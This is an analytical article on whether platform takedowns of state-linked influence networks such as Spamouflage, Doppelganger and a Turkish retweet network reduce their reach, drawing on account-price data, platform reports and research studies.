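The openly labelled accounts were about two and a half times as densely connected as the network as a whole. The difference is real, because random groups of 915 accounts had a density of only about 0.005. But it is unsurprising, since many of the labelled accounts belonged to groups whose purpose was to retweet one another.

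Removing the accounts changed the rest of the network very little. Merhi and colleagues report that density fell by 20%, but that figure comes from rounding 0.0046 up to 0.005 and 0.0042 down to 0.004. The actual fall is about 8%.

The paper cites this stability as support for a discreet backbone, but the 915 accounts were only 8% of the network. Most networks averaging more than 50 links per account would look much the same after losing 8% of their members. The "discreet" accounts are the other 92%, and they include anyone who, like most people, didn't mention a role or a group in their profile.

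The link counts do not fit well with the idea that the discreet accounts formed a hidden backbone. Removing the openly labelled accounts, 8% of the total, removed 22% of the links, whereas removing 8% of accounts at random would remove about 15%. The labelled accounts were better connected, with about 158 links each, counting both directions, compared with about 101 for the others. A few hundred of the discreet accounts could still have been especially important in holding the network together, but to show this, Merhi and colleagues would have had to identify those accounts and remove them separately.

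Another problem is that the network combines tweets from 2009 to early 2020 with tweets from accounts created in 2020, so most of the old accounts had stopped tweeting before most of the new ones existed. Twitter could never have removed 915 accounts from this network, because its members were never all active at the same time.

Twitter's own suspensions would provide a more realistic test. By December 2021, Twitter had suspended 31% of the new accounts, a much bigger loss than 8%. But Merhi and colleagues collected tweets only up to the start of January 2021, before most of those suspensions, so their data can't show whether the surviving accounts kept retweeting one another, found new partners or gave up.

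### Did the audience come back too?

Merhi and colleagues studied accounts, tweets and links, which don't show how many real people saw the posts. The new accounts had posted at least 9.3 million tweets by early January 2021, and the total may be higher because Twitter supplied no more than 3,200 per account. But a network can be very active without finding an audience, as the Chinese bot farm on X showed.

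Researchers don't know much about the old network's audience either. The median account had 207 followers, but the mean was 4,274 because 60 accounts had more than 100,000 each. Tweets received an average of 3.7 likes, replies, retweets and quotes, some of which must have come from the network's own retweet rings.

Grossman and colleagues also report that 99.2% of tweets from nine AK Davam accounts got no engagement. But 98.9% of those tweets were retweets, which don't collect likes of their own, so the figure is almost no help in judging whether the ring benefited the people it was amplifying.

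A network that loses its few popular accounts could lose most of its audience even if it replaces every account. Suppose one account has 100,000 followers and 99 others have 200 each. Together they have 119,800 followers, counting people once for each account they follow. If Twitter suspends all 100 and the operator opens 100 new accounts with 200 followers each, the total falls to 20,000. A study that counted only accounts would report a full recovery despite the 83% drop in followers.

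Researchers could look for such losses in the 169 matched pairs by comparing how many followers and likes each account had before its suspension with how many its probable replacement had six months later. Merhi and colleagues did not make this comparison, and they would also have needed to find out who the followers were. An account that lost 5,000 real readers and gained 5,000 fellow members through follow trains would seem to have recovered completely.

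### Evidence since 2021

Later reports describe plenty of pro-government manipulation in Turkey, but they don't establish what happened to this network. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns* found that 77 of the 7,340 removed accounts, about 1%, had also pushed fake trends, and that new accounts kept joining in after Twitter's purges. So a small part of the network was involved in a trade that continued, but agencies sold fake trends to advertisers as well as political customers.

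Meta's *Q2 2023 Adversarial Threat Report* (2023) describes another operation aimed at people in Turkey, which Meta linked to four social media agencies. It ran invented brands, with their own logos and hashtags, on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and TikTok. Medya News reports that Meta removed 60 Facebook accounts, 37 pages, two groups and 20 Instagram accounts. One of the pages was the first to share a sponsored fake video about Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, Erdoğan's opponent in the 2023 presidential election, and Erdoğan showed the video at his rallies. The operation served the same political side as the 2020 network but worked quite differently, through agencies running branded pages rather than party supporters in retweet rings, and no published evidence shows that the same people were behind both.

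Freedom House's *Turkey*, which assesses internet freedom there in the year to May 2025, concludes that online troll networks "continued to amplify progovernment disinformation". It does not trace any of these networks to the accounts that Twitter removed. Researchers would now find that hard to do, because in 2023 Twitter ended the free academic access that Merhi and colleagues relied on.

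## Do other networks come back after takedowns?

Some networks come back repeatedly. Platforms began removing accounts from a Chinese operation known as Spamouflage in 2019, and it was still posting about American politics in October 2026. Coming back can mean that operators open new accounts, post the same material elsewhere, keep their websites running, or regain their former audience. Researchers have plenty of evidence that accounts, content and websites return, but very little that audiences do.

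### 151 matches against three

Merhi and colleagues also searched for replacement accounts, mainly by looking for similar usernames, among accounts that Twitter had removed from Chinese networks and from Russia's Internet Research Agency. Twitter had published two sets of accounts for each country, so the researchers could check whether accounts in the later set continued accounts in the earlier one. They found 151 matches for China and three for Russia.

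It would be easy to conclude that Chinese operators rebuilt their accounts and Russian operators didn't. But the sets were very different sizes.

| | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier set | 4,301 accounts (September 2019) | 3,613 accounts (October 2018) |
| Later set | 23,750 accounts (May 2020) | 416 accounts (January 2019) |
| Possible pairs | 102 million | 1.5 million |
| Matches | 151 | 3 |
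| Matches per million possible pairs | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The Chinese comparison involved 68 times as many possible pairs, so coincidence alone could produce far more matches there. It produced 50 times as many. The three Russian matches are too few for a reliable rate, but these figures don't show that Chinese operators were more likely to reuse names. The later Russian set also had only 416 accounts. If each had replaced one earlier account, they could have replaced at most 12% of the originals.

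Creation dates are better evidence that the Chinese network rebuilt. ASPI, an Australian research institute, found that most of the accounts in Twitter's 2020 data on China were created at the end of 2019, a few months after Twitter's first takedown that August. Their operators were expanding or replacing the network, whether or not the names matched.

Few matches can also mean that operators leave nothing to match. Meta gives the example of Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation it first exposed in 2019. The operation typically used a fake account to post a single article and then abandoned the account, sometimes within minutes of creating it. Such an operation has no personas to replace, so it could continue for years without producing a match.

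The Internet Research Agency, by contrast, did build personas. Its fake Tennessee Republican account, @TEN_GOP, had more than 150,000 followers, and Merhi and colleagues found two backup accounts for it. But they could search only the accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian. In *Suspended accounts align with the Internet Research Agency misinformation campaign*, Serafino, Zhou and colleagues (2023) examined tweets from the 2016 US election and found a group of other suspended accounts, about 60 times as numerous as the agency's, that shared similar material. Some of these may have been Russian accounts that Twitter never identified. But real Trump supporters who broke Twitter's rules could look much the same, so the figure is weak evidence of how many Russian accounts Twitter missed.

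Russian activity continued after 2019. Before the 2022 midterms, *Same Schmitz, Different Day* (Ronzaud, Stubbs and Williams, 2022) reported that suspected Russian actors had renewed their efforts to reach far-right audiences in the United States.

### Spamouflage, 2019 to 2026

In *Spamouflage*, a report for Graphika, a company that tracks online networks, Nimmo, Eib and Tamora (2019) described a network of fake and hijacked accounts that attacked Hong Kong's protesters on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook. The accounts mixed political posts with pictures of scenery, basketball and models, apparently as camouflage. Twitter had removed related accounts in August 2019, according to Serabian and Foster (2021) of the security firm Mandiant, but the network was still active well into September.

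*Return of the (Spamouflage) Dragon* (Nimmo, François and colleagues, 2020) found that the Spamouflage network was posting again in early 2020. Some of its accounts were new. Others had existed for a while and posted only spam, and others seemed to have been stolen from real users, especially in Bangladesh.

The network's reach then grew, even though platforms kept removing its accounts, often within hours of a post. Until mid-2020, Graphika had seen only the network's own accounts react to its posts. By early 2021, the people who had shared the posts included a Venezuelan foreign minister, a Pakistani politician and a former British MP, according to *Spamouflage Breakout* by Nimmo, Hubert and Cheng.

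Most of this success came from a few Twitter accounts with more developed personas. The most important was "He Jingrun", supposedly a young woman, whose profile picture came from an older Chinese website. Chinese ambassadors retweeted her dozens of times, and Huawei Europe, which had over five million followers, did so once. A Panamanian news channel reposted one of her videos and tagged her. There is no sign that any of them knew the account was fake.

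Twitter suspended the account of the persona He Jingrun in early January 2021. A new account in the same name began tweeting on 16 January, with screenshots meant to prove that it belonged to the same woman, evidently because the operators thought they had to persuade her old followers to move. The new account was created in 2011, so it was either an old spare or somebody else's. Another persona, Li Ruoshui, was already on its fourth account, whose username looks like random letters, so a search for similar usernames would probably miss it.

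Meta's removal in August 2023 was much larger, at 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 Pages. Meta reported in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (2023) that it had for the first time connected the activity as one operation, and had linked it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

Meta found groups of operators in different parts of China who worked in shifts, with breaks for lunch and supper, and who seemed to get their internet access and instructions from a central source. Hundreds of accounts posted the same "personal" comments, occasionally with what looked like a serial number attached. Removing the accounts from an operation like this leaves its staff, offices and list of comments in place.

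The operators also had little real audience to lose. About 560,000 accounts followed the Pages, but Meta thinks the operators bought many of the Pages from spammers, fake followers included. Pages that posted in Chinese and English had followers mainly in Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil. An operator who can buy followers can replace them as easily as they replace accounts.

A year later, Spamouflage was active on more than 40 platforms, according to Graphika's *The Americans*, published before the 2024 US election. In April 2026, it was targeting exiled Tibetans as they elected their parliament, according to DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026).

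On 30 October 2026, four days before the US midterms, Graphika reported three more sets of accounts on X, some of them posing as American voters. Graphika's *The #Americans* includes an unusually clear case of replacement. X had removed an account called @speedysmm, which Graphika had linked to Spamouflage. A second account, @speedysmm4547, mentioned the old account in its profile and told users to follow the new one. It had 13,700 followers and regularly got reactions from real users as well as fake ones. Its early posts, on unrelated subjects, stopped in 2012, so the operators may have bought it, stolen it or kept it as a backup.

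In another set, four accounts with a history of Spamouflage activity amplified a conservative persona with 14,700 followers. The third set involved a Philippine culture account with more than 200,000 followers, which had been silent from 2022 to 2024 and was now posting divisive material about the United States. Graphika couldn't tell whether the operators had hijacked the account or bought it. Either way, they got a large following without having to build one, although people who followed the account for Philippine culture may have little interest in attacks on American democracy.

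Most of the engagement across the three sets still came from the networks' own accounts. Darren Linvill, who has tracked Spamouflage at Clemson, called it "famously bad at mimicking real Americans" and saw "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation", according to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026).

That judgement fits most of the evidence since 2019, apart from the brief success in 2020. But Linvill was talking about persuasion. He thinks the network has been more effective at suppressing information, because its accounts often harass members of the Chinese diaspora. A replacement account can harass someone without regaining any followers, as long as it can reach that person.

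It's also uncertain how far Spamouflage is a single network. Researchers apply the name to activity with similar targets, habits and mistakes. Graphika linked some of the 2026 accounts to it partly because they had attacked Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese businessman, and the spiritual group Falun Gong. It also noticed punctuation typical of someone typing English on a Chinese-language keyboard. These are reasonable clues, but a different office or contractor with the same targets could leave the same ones. The note in @speedysmm4547's profile is much stronger evidence of continuity, but it covers only one account.

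### Doppelganger's websites

The Russian campaign Doppelganger relies less on its accounts. Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the campaign began copying the websites of European news outlets and posting anti-Ukraine articles on the copies. It used simple fake accounts to spread links to these articles. Meta first removed the campaign's accounts in September 2022 and later traced them to two Russian companies, Structura and the Social Design Agency, which the European Union has since sanctioned.

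The campaign kept going on a large scale. By August 2023, Meta had blocked tens of thousands of attempts to run new fake accounts and Pages, and had blocked people from sharing links to more than 2,000 of the campaign's domains. Whenever Meta blocked one of the main fake sites, the operators posted links to other addresses that forwarded readers to it.

Meta can block a link on Facebook, but it can't take the website offline. Many of the fake sites were still publishing in August 2023, and the campaign had added copies of the Washington Post and Fox News. Someone who found a link on another platform could still read the articles.

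The operators seem to have given up on building an audience through the accounts themselves. Many of their Pages had names made of two adjectives, such as "Frizzy Impeccable". Meta saw no real people amplifying them, and a fake Washington Post interview with Ukraine's president got no engagement on its platforms. However, Meta was judging its own enforcement and couldn't see how many people visited the websites.

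The campaign's persistence is poor evidence that it worked. Meta suggests that the companies behind it wanted to impress their clients and had reason to keep going, despite the poor results, as long as somebody paid them. A contractor can report thousands of posts and a long list of websites to a client who has no easy way to check who read them.

Doppelganger has survived several more years of enforcement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) still ranked it as the most persistent Russian operation the company had disrupted since 2017. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) discusses Doppelganger's "changing operations" under the heading "Beyond Brute Force", which suggests that the operators now rely less on sheer numbers.

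### The 968 accounts

The US action against a Russian bot farm in July 2024 went further than most takedowns. Investigators searched 968 X accounts and seized two web domains that the operators had used to create the bot farm. X suspended the accounts that were still online. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, American, Canadian and Dutch agencies also published a technical description of the software so that platforms could recognise it if the Russian government used it again.

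To rebuild after this, the operators would need new accounts, new domains, and software that platforms couldn't already detect. But the Federal Security Service, which ran the bot farm, still had its staff in Russia and good reason to try again.

The announcement came on the day of the action, so it shows what the operators lost but not what they did next. A successor network would be hard to recognise, because the software had invented the people behind the accounts and could invent others without telling anyone that they replaced the old ones.

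NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that Kremlin-backed groups were renewing familiar tactics before the 2026 midterms, including fake posts that imitated news outlets. Russia has several such groups, so their activity doesn't show that anyone rebuilt this bot farm.

### Jihadists who want to be found

Some research on returning accounts comes from the study of terrorism. *Resurgent Insurgents* examined jihadists who opened new Twitter accounts after being suspended. It used new methods to identify the returning accounts and concluded that suspension disrupted terrorists less than people had thought.

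It also concluded that researchers had underestimated how much suspensions distorted their data. If one man loses nine accounts and opens a tenth, for example, a researcher who counts accounts will record ten jihadists, nine of whom seem to have stopped posting.

These findings may not apply to political bot networks. A jihadist with committed supporters can expect some of them to look for his new account, and perhaps to help others find it, but hardly anybody would look for the replacement of a bot like Frizzy Impeccable. The Turkish retweet rings are probably more like the jihadist networks, because their members knew one another and announced their return.

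### Moving to other platforms

An operation can also survive a takedown by keeping its material where the platform can't remove it. If YouTube deletes a video, for example, people can still tweet a copy stored elsewhere. Researchers studying the online dispute over the White Helmets, the Syrian volunteer group, found content stored on several platforms and then brought into conversations on Twitter. People used less mainstream platforms partly to protect themselves from what they saw as the threat of censorship by the big companies.

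Spamouflage moved in the same direction, though perhaps with less planning. In 2019 it concentrated on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. By 2023, Meta had found it on more than 50 platforms and forums, including a Nigerian forum and a local Australian one. Much of its Facebook activity by then consisted of links to articles posted elsewhere. Meta thinks its automatic removals probably encouraged the move.

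A single article could appear hundreds of times across these sites, so removing it completely would require many companies to act. But Meta points out that the operators may only have been trying to meet a production quota. They also kept trying to promote the links on larger platforms, which suggests they didn't find much of an audience on the small ones.

Sometimes an operation doesn't need to move because one company removes its accounts and another leaves them up. By early 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory had found dozens of accounts still active on X that Meta had already identified, including 81 linked to China, according to DiResta. Companies used to warn one another about such accounts, but X had largely stopped taking part by then.

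The people behind an operation may also have reasons to continue that no single platform can remove. In another study, researchers interviewed 19 participants in influence operations about Venezuela, who described how they evaded Twitter's penalties and recovered from them. Some worked for the government's side, which had a platform outside Twitter's control where operatives could log their activity and receive benefits.

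### Networks that stay gone

These cases can't be used to estimate how often networks return, because researchers are more likely to report on the ones that do. A returning network produces new posts and mistakes that they can compare with the old data, while few people would write a report about a network that has produced nothing since its takedown.

Undetected returns cause the opposite error, making the return rate look too low. Suppose platforms remove 100 networks and 40 come back, but investigators recognise only 30 of those. If they publish only the cases they recognise, every network in their reports has come back. If they assume that every network they haven't seen again has stopped, they count the ten they missed as successful takedowns and get a return rate of 30% instead of 40%.

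A network that changes its names, subjects and habits may be recorded as a new one. Takedowns would then look more successful than they are, because the old network would seem to have disappeared.

Meta's *Q2 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2024) lists 39 covert networks from Russia, 30 from Iran and 11 from China that the company had disrupted since 2017, which gives some idea of how many cases a proper study would need to follow. Spamouflage and Doppelganger attract attention because they are so persistent, so they are a poor guide to the other networks. Researchers would have to choose networks when platforms removed them, before anyone knew which would return, and then search for all of them in the same way for several years.

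A search for returning networks would need to cover a long period. In 2023, Meta removed a small network in Turkey and Iran that it connected to one it had taken down in 2018. The newer network had 22 Facebook accounts, 21 Pages and seven Instagram accounts, and Meta says it caught them before they built an audience. Someone who checked in 2021 might reasonably have concluded that the 2018 network had not come back.

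The Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts are a weak example of a network that didn't return, though they may look like the best candidate. Only three accounts in the later set appeared to be replacements, but that set was small and included only accounts that Twitter had attributed to Russia. Stronger evidence would have to come from the operators' side, such as a cancelled contract or staff testimony that the work had stopped.

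Outsiders are also less likely than before to notice when a network returns to X. DiResta describes X's August 2026 disclosure as its first public takedown in years. A network that came back in 2024 could have disappeared again without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

It may be hard to tell whether a network has really gone quiet or people only expect it to have. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres in Russia owned by the technology company Yandex. Posts on X claimed that Russian-run accounts had promptly fallen silent among supporters of Donald Trump, Reform UK and Germany's AfD party. The six most widely shared claims received 6.3 million views.

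The most cited chart measured automated traffic from Yandex's network, which comes mainly from the software that indexes pages for its search engine. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* examined the accounts themselves. In AfD-related communities, 1,022 accounts published 40,365 posts on Sunday 11 October, down 4% from 42,040 posts by 1,037 accounts a week earlier. Sunday totals in these communities had recently risen or fallen by as much as 38% in a week.

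## Do takedowns still reduce reach?

Takedowns can still reduce reach, especially when the suspended accounts had real followers, because the operator needs time to win followers back. But an account that only likes or reposts other people's messages doesn't need followers, and its operator can often replace it for a few cents.

### What a fake account costs

Many platforms text a code to anyone who opens an account, to check that a person with a phone is behind it. Sellers with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for customers who want fake accounts. Researchers at Cambridge track the sellers' prices daily for more than 500 platforms, and in December 2025 they published an analysis of a year of these prices in *Science*.

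Phone verification for an X or Instagram account cost an average of $0.10 in the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. It cost $0.11 for TikTok and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Prices varied more by the phone number's country, averaging $0.08 for Russia, $0.10 for the UK and $0.26 for the United States, but $4.93 for Japan, which the researchers attribute to SIM card costs and photo ID rules.

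The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* explains that each price is for one text-message verification, which doesn't always produce a working account. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% with another. If a buyer had to pay for failed attempts, a working account would cost 48 cents at 10 cents per verification and a 21% success rate.

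A fake account can also cost less than published prices suggest, because several accounts can share a phone number. If a number costs 50 cents and everything else an account needs costs 10 cents, an account with its own number costs 60 cents, but five accounts sharing a number cost only 20 cents each. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, applied this reasoning to published prices and found that estimates based on one number per account were 1.6 to 4.3 times too high.

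Accounts with a history cost far more. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 38,000 accounts listed for sale and found median prices of $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok. These are asking prices, and they presumably cover followers and age as well as the login. The typical Instagram listing cost about 3,000 times as much as a bare verification, so an established account may be much harder for an operator to replace.

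### The raid on a SIM-card service

In October 2025, police in Latvia raided a service that rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports that the Europol-supported operation led to seven arrests. Investigators seized 40,000 SIM cards, five servers and 1,200 SIM boxes, which are devices that run many cards at once. Customers had used the service to open nearly 50 million fake accounts.

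That is 1,250 accounts for each SIM card police seized. The real figure is probably lower, because the service may have used and discarded many other cards. The cards' phone numbers worked on more than 160 online services, according to the State Police of Latvia's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru*, so even 1,250 accounts per card would mean an average of only about eight on each service.

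Both agencies describe fraud, such as fake shops and WhatsApp messages from people posing as a son or daughter who needs money, and neither links the service to political campaigns. The raid could still have made political accounts more expensive if their operators bought from the same market, but the *Science* analysis can't show whether it did, because its data end in July 2025.

Other evidence suggests that the trade adapts. After a Russian law banned third parties from registering accounts, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept selling numbers from other countries. In August 2026, ten months after the Latvian raid, the security company DomainTools reported in its *SecuritySnack* (2026) that markets for resold accounts had continued to expand since late 2024.

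### What platforms removed when researchers bought likes

Since 2019, the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga has tested platforms by buying fake engagement for its own non-political posts and recording how much of it remains. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) covers the sixth and latest round, from September to November 2025, in which the centre bought engagement for 126 posts on seven platforms and identified 30,011 accounts that delivered it.

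| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

The report gives inconsistent figures for X and TikTok. According to its summary, X removed about half of the fake accounts and interactions, which fits the engagement figure but is well below the 82% of accounts in the detailed results. For TikTok, the text and the table give different figures for the engagement that remained.

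Platforms removed an average of 50% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. This is an improvement, although the average counts every platform equally and would be 43% without VKontakte, a Russian network.

Removing accounts didn't necessarily remove the engagement purchased from them. VKontakte deleted nearly all of the accounts but left their engagement in place, and Bluesky removed more than half without any drop in engagement. On average, about three-quarters of the purchased engagement arrived within 72 hours. If a platform's ranking software counts those likes while a post is new, suspending the accounts three weeks later is too late to stop the likes from lifting the post in people's feeds.

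The test can't show whether that happened, because it measured what stayed online, not how many real people saw the posts. Its accounts also came from ten commercial sellers, and such accounts probably attract more suspicion than carefully run ones. When the researchers reported some of the fake accounts still online after five weeks, X removed only 2.5% of them within five days. Those accounts had already survived X's own checks, so they were presumably harder to judge.

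Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also got views without followers, by buying fake accounts that were ready to place adverts. They spent €130 on adverts, which received 206,234 views, though some of the viewers may not have been people. An operator who can pay the platform to distribute a message has less reason to worry about losing an account's followers.

### Thirty days or three

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose an operator wants to keep 1,000 accounts running by replacing each one as soon as the platform suspends it. Each account costs $0.10, and every day it gains ten real followers and likes 50 posts.

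| | Each account lasts 30 days | Each account lasts 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts needed each day | 33 | 333 |
| Cost of new accounts each day | $3.33 | $33.33 |
| Average followers per account | 150 | 15 |
| Followers of the whole network | 150,000 | 15,000 |
| Likes each day | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The number of new accounts needed each day to maintain a network is its size divided by the number of days an account lasts. At any moment the average account is halfway through its life, so its following is the number of followers it gains per day multiplied by half its lifetime in days.

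If the platform removes accounts ten times as fast, this operator spends an extra $30 a day, which hardly matters. The network also loses nine-tenths of its followers, a serious loss if the operator wants people to read the accounts' posts. The number of likes doesn't change. To reduce it, the platform would have to cancel the likes before its ranking software acts on them, or make the operator run out of accounts.

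On real platforms the loss of followers could be more than tenfold, because popular accounts often attract new followers faster. The loss could also matter less than the table suggests, because accounts with few followers can still reach readers, as the 686 accounts that replied to politicians on X did.

A message can also keep spreading after the account that posted it is suspended. Most people who saw posts from the largest deceptive network of 2020 saw them because users outside the network had reshared them. Shortly before the 2024 US election, X suspended accounts that officials and researchers had linked to Russia. The accounts had posted three false videos about voting. Two of the videos had already circulated widely, and other accounts were still hosting them after the suspensions, according to Ideastream's *X takes down accounts associated with Russian influence operation group*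 (2024).

### How fast Twitter was in 2022

Twitter suspended some accounts much faster than in the illustration. Pierri, Luceri and colleagues (2022), in *How does Twitter account moderation work?*, followed accounts that tweeted about Russia's invasion of Ukraine or the French presidential election. By 23 May 2022, Twitter had suspended 14% of the 863,017 accounts in the war discussion that were opened between 22 February and 28 April. For the French election, it suspended 9% of 80,623 new accounts. In both cases, the median suspended account lasted one day.

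If every fake account lasted one day, the operator in the illustration would need 1,000 new ones a day and could hardly build a following. But the median describes only the accounts that Twitter caught. If half of an operator's accounts last one day and the other half last 100, the average lifetime is about 50 days. A network of 1,000 then needs only about 20 new accounts a day, and nearly all the accounts running at any moment are long-lived. So a platform can suspend many accounts within hours while the network's audience barely changes.

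The one-day figure is probably also too low. Twitter didn't publish suspension dates, so Pierri and colleagues instead used the last time each account appeared in their data. An account that sent its only tweet about the war on the day it was opened, and was suspended a month later, would count as having lasted zero days.

New accounts that Twitter left alone gained more followers than those it suspended. Suspensions gave accounts less time to attract followers, but that can't fully explain the gap, which remained when Pierri and colleagues compared accounts with similar lifespans. People may have been less willing to follow the suspended accounts, many of which posted spam.

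### The accounts in the 2018 purge

Twitter removed many older accounts in the summer of 2018. For *On Twitter Purge*, Chowdhury, Allen and colleagues (2020) listed 560 million followers of the 100 most-followed users. They checked these accounts in August and again in September, and found that Twitter had suspended 2.4 million in between. More than 60% of the suspended accounts were at least two years old, and their follower counts were distributed much like those of ordinary users.

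A new account bought for ten cents can't immediately replace one that has gained followers for two years, so the purge may have removed audiences that operators would struggle to rebuild. Twitter had left many of the purged accounts alone for years. But an old account hasn't necessarily been active for long. The purge included 54,266 accounts opened in July 2014 that each followed exactly seven users and had no tweets or followers, so they hadn't reached anyone when Twitter suspended them.

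Chowdhury and colleagues described the suspended accounts but did not measure reach afterwards. Politics was a major theme of the accounts' tweets, but many promoted music awards or products. Some of the accounts may have belonged to real people who broke the rules.

### After the Capitol riot

The best evidence that a mass removal can reduce reach comes from January 2021. After the attack on the US Capitol that month, Twitter removed 70,000 accounts that had been spreading misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (*Nature*, 2024) examined a panel of more than 500,000 active users and found that less misinformation circulated after the removal. People who had followed the removed accounts also shared less of it. The number of panel members sharing material from the QAnon conspiracy movement fell from about 650 to about 200 in two weeks.

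The size of the effect is uncertain because the panel's data can't fully separate the removals from other events at the time. Twitter suspended Donald Trump in the same days, and the riot may have made some people less keen to share stories about a stolen election. Earlier research on removing people from platforms had produced contradictory results, according to Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming accounts after the January 6th insurrection at the US Capitol*, though some of it found benefits even when the people moved elsewhere.

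Removing bots would probably not work as well. Twitter chose the 70,000 accounts for what they shared, and most probably belonged to real people. A person who loses an account may have spent years gaining its followers, can't open a thousand others, and may give up or move to another platform. The followers had chosen to read that person and were passing on what they read, so the removal left them with less to share. Removing a bot with 20 followers, most of them other bots, would affect hardly anyone's sharing.

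The result is more likely to apply to the few accounts in a deceptive network that have an audience, such as the personas that Chinese ambassadors retweeted in 2020. Even then, an operator with staff and a budget may try harder to come back than an angry individual.

### Judging a takedown of 13,000 accounts

On 14 October 2026, X said it had suspended 13,000 accounts linked to influence operations involving Iran, China and Russia before the US midterms. The networks used fake accounts to post and amplify content about candidates "across the political spectrum", according to *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026). X did not disclose how many accounts it linked to each country.

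A total like this is a poor measure of reach. If all 13,000 accounts only liked and reposted, and had no real followers, removing them might barely change how many people saw their posts. If ten of them had 100,000 real followers each, removing those ten could matter more than removing the other 12,990. In 2020, Twitter at least reported a Chinese operation's 23,750 core accounts separately from the roughly 150,000 that amplified them.

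To judge the October takedown, outsiders would need to know how old the accounts were and how many real users saw their posts in the weeks before and after X acted. The later figure would need to include users who saw posts from any replacement accounts that X found. Comparing the two figures could still mislead, because people read more about politics as an election approaches. X could account for this by comparing networks that it suspended on different dates.

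ABC News reported that Spamouflage was still active on X two weeks after the announcement. Nobody outside X knows whether the October takedown included any Spamouflage accounts, so the network's continued activity doesn't show that the takedown failed.

The number is also small compared with X's total suspensions. X told British MPs that it had suspended 800 million accounts in a year (Milmo, 2026, *X suspends 800m accounts in one year*), or about 13,000 every nine minutes. Most of those were presumably ordinary spam, so the October accounts may have mattered more than you would expect from their number, but X would have to provide the evidence.

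Operators may also have replacements ready. In January 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said the Chinese government had a pool of 5 to 10 million accounts registered before X tightened its sign-up rules (Zhang, 2026, *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*). Bier was explaining why pornography floods X's search results during unrest in China, hiding news of protests. If his estimate is right, even 13,000 Chinese accounts would be less than 0.3% of the pool. Accounts used for flooding don't need followers, so removing them sooner would do little until the pool ran low.

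Removing a network with no audience can still be worthwhile. DiResta argues that failed operations are worth disrupting because a network left alone can build up legitimacy. On this view, takedowns help mostly by keeping accounts from gaining an audience, a real benefit but one that is very hard to measure.

### When the suspended account belongs to a person

Detectors misclassify some people as bots, and faster removal makes this harder to avoid, because a platform that decides within three days has less behaviour to judge than one that waits thirty. New users are most at risk. Many people join during a war or an election, and they may post a lot about a single subject, as a new bot would.

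A wrongful suspension also harms the account holder more than a correct one does. The operator of a fake account can buy another for ten cents, but a real person may lose followers and friends built up over years. Someone suspended in the week before an election gains little from winning an appeal a month later.

Nobody outside the platforms knows how often they suspend real people by mistake. Chowdhury and colleagues note that Twitter admitted sometimes doing this and that it could restore the accounts. *X allegedly suspends hundreds of Palestinian accounts amid Israel-Gaza war* (The New Arab, October 2023) reported an allegation of large-scale wrongful suspensions but did not prove it. Even a tiny error rate would affect many people. One mistake in every thousand of X's 800 million suspensions would mean 800,000 accounts wrongly suspended.

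### Slowing the message instead

Platforms can also reduce reach without suspending anyone. They could limit reshares, perhaps by making it harder to share a post that has already passed through several strangers. The largest networks of 2020 found most of their audience through reshares, and a limit wouldn't require the platform to decide who was fake. But it would also slow honest news and campaigning, as Guess and colleagues' experiment with Facebook feeds suggests. It would do little about networks that rely on replies or adverts.

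Another option is to give suspicious engagement less weight in ranking. Suppose a post has 100 likes from real people and 900 bought ones. If the ranking software counts each bought like as a tenth of a like, the post ranks as though it had 190 likes instead of 1,000. If the detector also wrongly discounts the likes of 20 real people, the total falls to 172. Those 20 people lose a little influence over one post, whereas a takedown based on the same mistakes would remove their accounts.

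Giving less weight to likes from accounts the platform distrusts is probably the best response to accounts that only amplify, because replacing them doesn't help their operator if the platform distrusts the replacements too. It would also deal with the likes that VKontakte left behind. But users might still see 1,000 likes and think the post was popular, unless the platform also changed the public count. People whose likes count for less may never find out, so they can't appeal. Outsiders also can't easily check how well the method works, because platforms keep their ranking systems private.

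### Making accounts more expensive

Higher account prices would multiply the effect of faster removal. In the illustration, the daily bill is the number of accounts times the price of each, divided by the number of days each one lasts. If accounts cost $0.10 and last three days, the bill is $33 a day. At the Japanese price of $4.93, it would be about $1,640 a day, or roughly $600,000 a year. A government could still afford that, but many small contractors couldn't.

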